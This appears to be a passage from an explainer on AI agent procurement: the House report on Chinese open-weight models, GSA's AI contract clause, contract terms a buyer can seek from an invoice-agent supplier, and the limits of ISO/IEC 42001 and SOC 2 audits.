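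The executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 doesn't require an agent's supplier to tell a business customer what the agent contains. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the order's three main parts cover the security of federal systems and critical infrastructure, a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing leading models, and criminal enforcement.

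### A proposed bar on Chinese models

Some members of Congress want federal buyers to go further and exclude certain base models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of an investigation into US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry began in April, when the committees wrote to companies including Anysphere, the maker of Cursor.

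Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the report's evidence that the companies had adopted these models widely. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families, defining significant use as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. It told the committees that replacing one of them could take up to six months, though it could stop most other uses almost immediately.

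The chairs made 12 recommendations, including a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would also cover federal agencies' own systems and would allow narrow waivers. Contractors don't have to follow these recommendations.

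Others doubt that a broad ban is wise. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) argues that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. In *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, Dille (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance defended such models because they lower costs across many industries.

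The government could enforce a bar only if it could identify the base models that contractors use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) acknowledges in the report's foreword that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on in other products without disclosing its origin. Payment records wouldn't help much. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, had never paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

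An inspector who had a contractor's model weights could compare them with those of known Chinese models, although this might not work on a model as heavily retrained as Composer 2. Contractors have also resisted giving that access. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, promised in a June 2026 draft of its AI contract clause that contractors would not have to disclose model weights, source code or trade secrets (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). If the proposed bar came with the same promise, an inspector would need the contractor's consent to make the comparison.

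Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a model like Composer 2 counts as Chinese. If a US company distilled a new model from Qwen, a lineage test would find no match, so a rule that covered such models would depend on the company's own records of its training data.

A ban would probably rely on signed statements from contractors, with heavy penalties for lying. That could work for a contractor that knows its base model, but less well for one that bought an agent from a supplier that had bought the model from someone else, because each company can only repeat what the previous one told it.

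### What large suppliers have accepted

GSA's clause helps show what suppliers will agree to, because they objected to several drafts in public. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to use only American AI systems and banned any AI component that a non-US entity had made or controlled. It would also have required contractors to identify every AI system they used in performing a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). After suppliers objected strongly, GSA replaced the ban in June with a duty to "maximize" the use of models under US control.

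Many suppliers were still unhappy. That August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. PSC (2026), a contractors' group, said the duties that contractors would have to pass on to developers of open-weight models were unworkable. This is a practical problem as well as a negotiating position, because a contractor that downloads a free model usually has no contract with its publisher beyond the licence and so can't make the publisher accept new duties.

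The final version of the GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers agents. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists the main duties. Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours, use best efforts to vet subcontractors, and obtain supplier statements from them. The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, which few private customers could negotiate.

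Under the clause described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safeguards, makes its answers more biased or worsens its performance. The government may test the model automatically and can stop using it at any time. If the government ends the contract because of a violation, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value.

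So even a very large customer gave up its ban on foreign components and accepted a limit on one kind of compensation. It kept the rights to prompt notice and to run its own tests. A private buyer with much less bargaining power might reasonably start by asking for those two rights.

### Which broken promises the wholesaler could detect

The wholesaler's chance of noticing a breach varies a lot from one contract term to another:

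| Term | What the wholesaler could ask for | Could it detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and sub-suppliers | The model's name and version, and every company that handles the invoices | Rarely without an independent auditor |
| Changes | 30 days' notice of a new model, system prompt or tool | Yes for the lookup tool's definition; otherwise only if the agent's results shift |
| Incidents | Notice within 72 hours of discovery | Usually only if the incident becomes public or appears in the wholesaler's logs |
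| Use of invoices | No training on them | Sometimes, with planted numbers |
| Audits | Regular identity tests, and access for an independent auditor | Yes, because a refusal is obvious |
| False statements | Compensation above the normal limit | Only if it can show that a statement was false |

GSA's term on changes covers only those that make a model materially worse in certain ways, so the contractor has to notice the effect before it has anything to report. The wholesaler would do better to list the changes that require notice, such as a new hash for the weights or the system prompt. The supplier then wouldn't have to judge whether a change mattered, and an auditor could later compare the notices with the supplier's records.

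Notice is also more useful when the buyer can try the new version before the switch. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends copying the part of GSA's clause that combines notice of a model change with access to the replacement and time for the buyer to test it. The wholesaler could run its saved invoices through both versions during the 30 days and keep the old one until it was satisfied. A supplier can offer this fairly easily with an open-weight model, because it controls when to switch. A supplier that rents a closed model depends on the developer's timetable. In 2025, for example, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, which would leave a supplier time to give its own customers 30 days.

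Incident notices can be slow to reach the last company in the chain. Suppose the lookup service rents its servers from a hosting company, and each company has 72 hours to tell its customer about a break-in. The hosting company tells the lookup service, which tells the supplier, which tells the wholesaler. If each takes the full 72 hours, the wholesaler hears after nine days. In the Drift theft, the attackers exported data for at least ten days. The wholesaler should ask for direct notice from any company that holds its credentials, and keep the power to revoke those credentials itself.

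EU data protection law already gives some buyers part of this. A supplier that processes personal data for a customer, such as the names and contact details often found in invoices, must allow audits and tell the customer about new subcontractors that will handle the data. However, these rights cover how the supplier handles personal data, so the supplier wouldn't have to say which base model it uses if the model's developer never receives any of that data.

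Liability terms matter most when detection is unlikely. If the supplier could save $5,000 by secretly using a cheaper model, and the wholesaler had a one-in-ten chance of finding out, the compensation would have to exceed $50,000 for the supplier to lose money on average. Many software contracts limit liability to about a year's fees, which might be $12,000 for a small invoice agent. A single diverted payment could cost the wholesaler much more than that, so it should try to keep the limit from applying to false statements about the model or losses from unannounced changes.

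A small company may not get all these terms. The change notice and the trial period are probably the best to insist on, because the wholesaler can use them without proving that anyone did something wrong.

### What certificates examine

Suppliers often answer such requests with a third-party certificate or report. Buyers of AI agents are most likely to see ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, both of which cover how a company works rather than a particular model.

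ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certification body checks whether the company has assessed the risks of its AI systems, assigned responsibility for them, and set up procedures for matters such as data provenance and suppliers. It also looks for evidence that staff follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. The company decides which activities the certificate covers, and may leave out some of the standard's controls if it can justify this. The auditors don't test whether the invoice agent resists a forged email or look for a backdoor in its weights.

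A SOC 2 report comes from an accounting firm and covers a supplier's security controls. The supplier can have it also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, so it is the better one to ask for.

Some of those tests are relevant to an agent. For example, an auditor may check whether the supplier approved changes to its software, but usually looks at only a sample. Suppose the supplier made 400 changes in a year, one of which replaced the model without approval. An auditor who examined 25 at random would have about a 6% chance of picking that one, and no chance if the supplier had never recorded it.

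A buyer can often learn more from the report's description of the system than from the auditor's overall opinion. The description shows which outside companies the auditor left out, which may include the cloud provider and the company that hosts the model. It also lists controls the supplier expects the customer to operate, such as removing access when an employee leaves. The wholesaler should also check when the period covered by the report ends, because a report on the year to June would not cover a model the supplier introduced in September.
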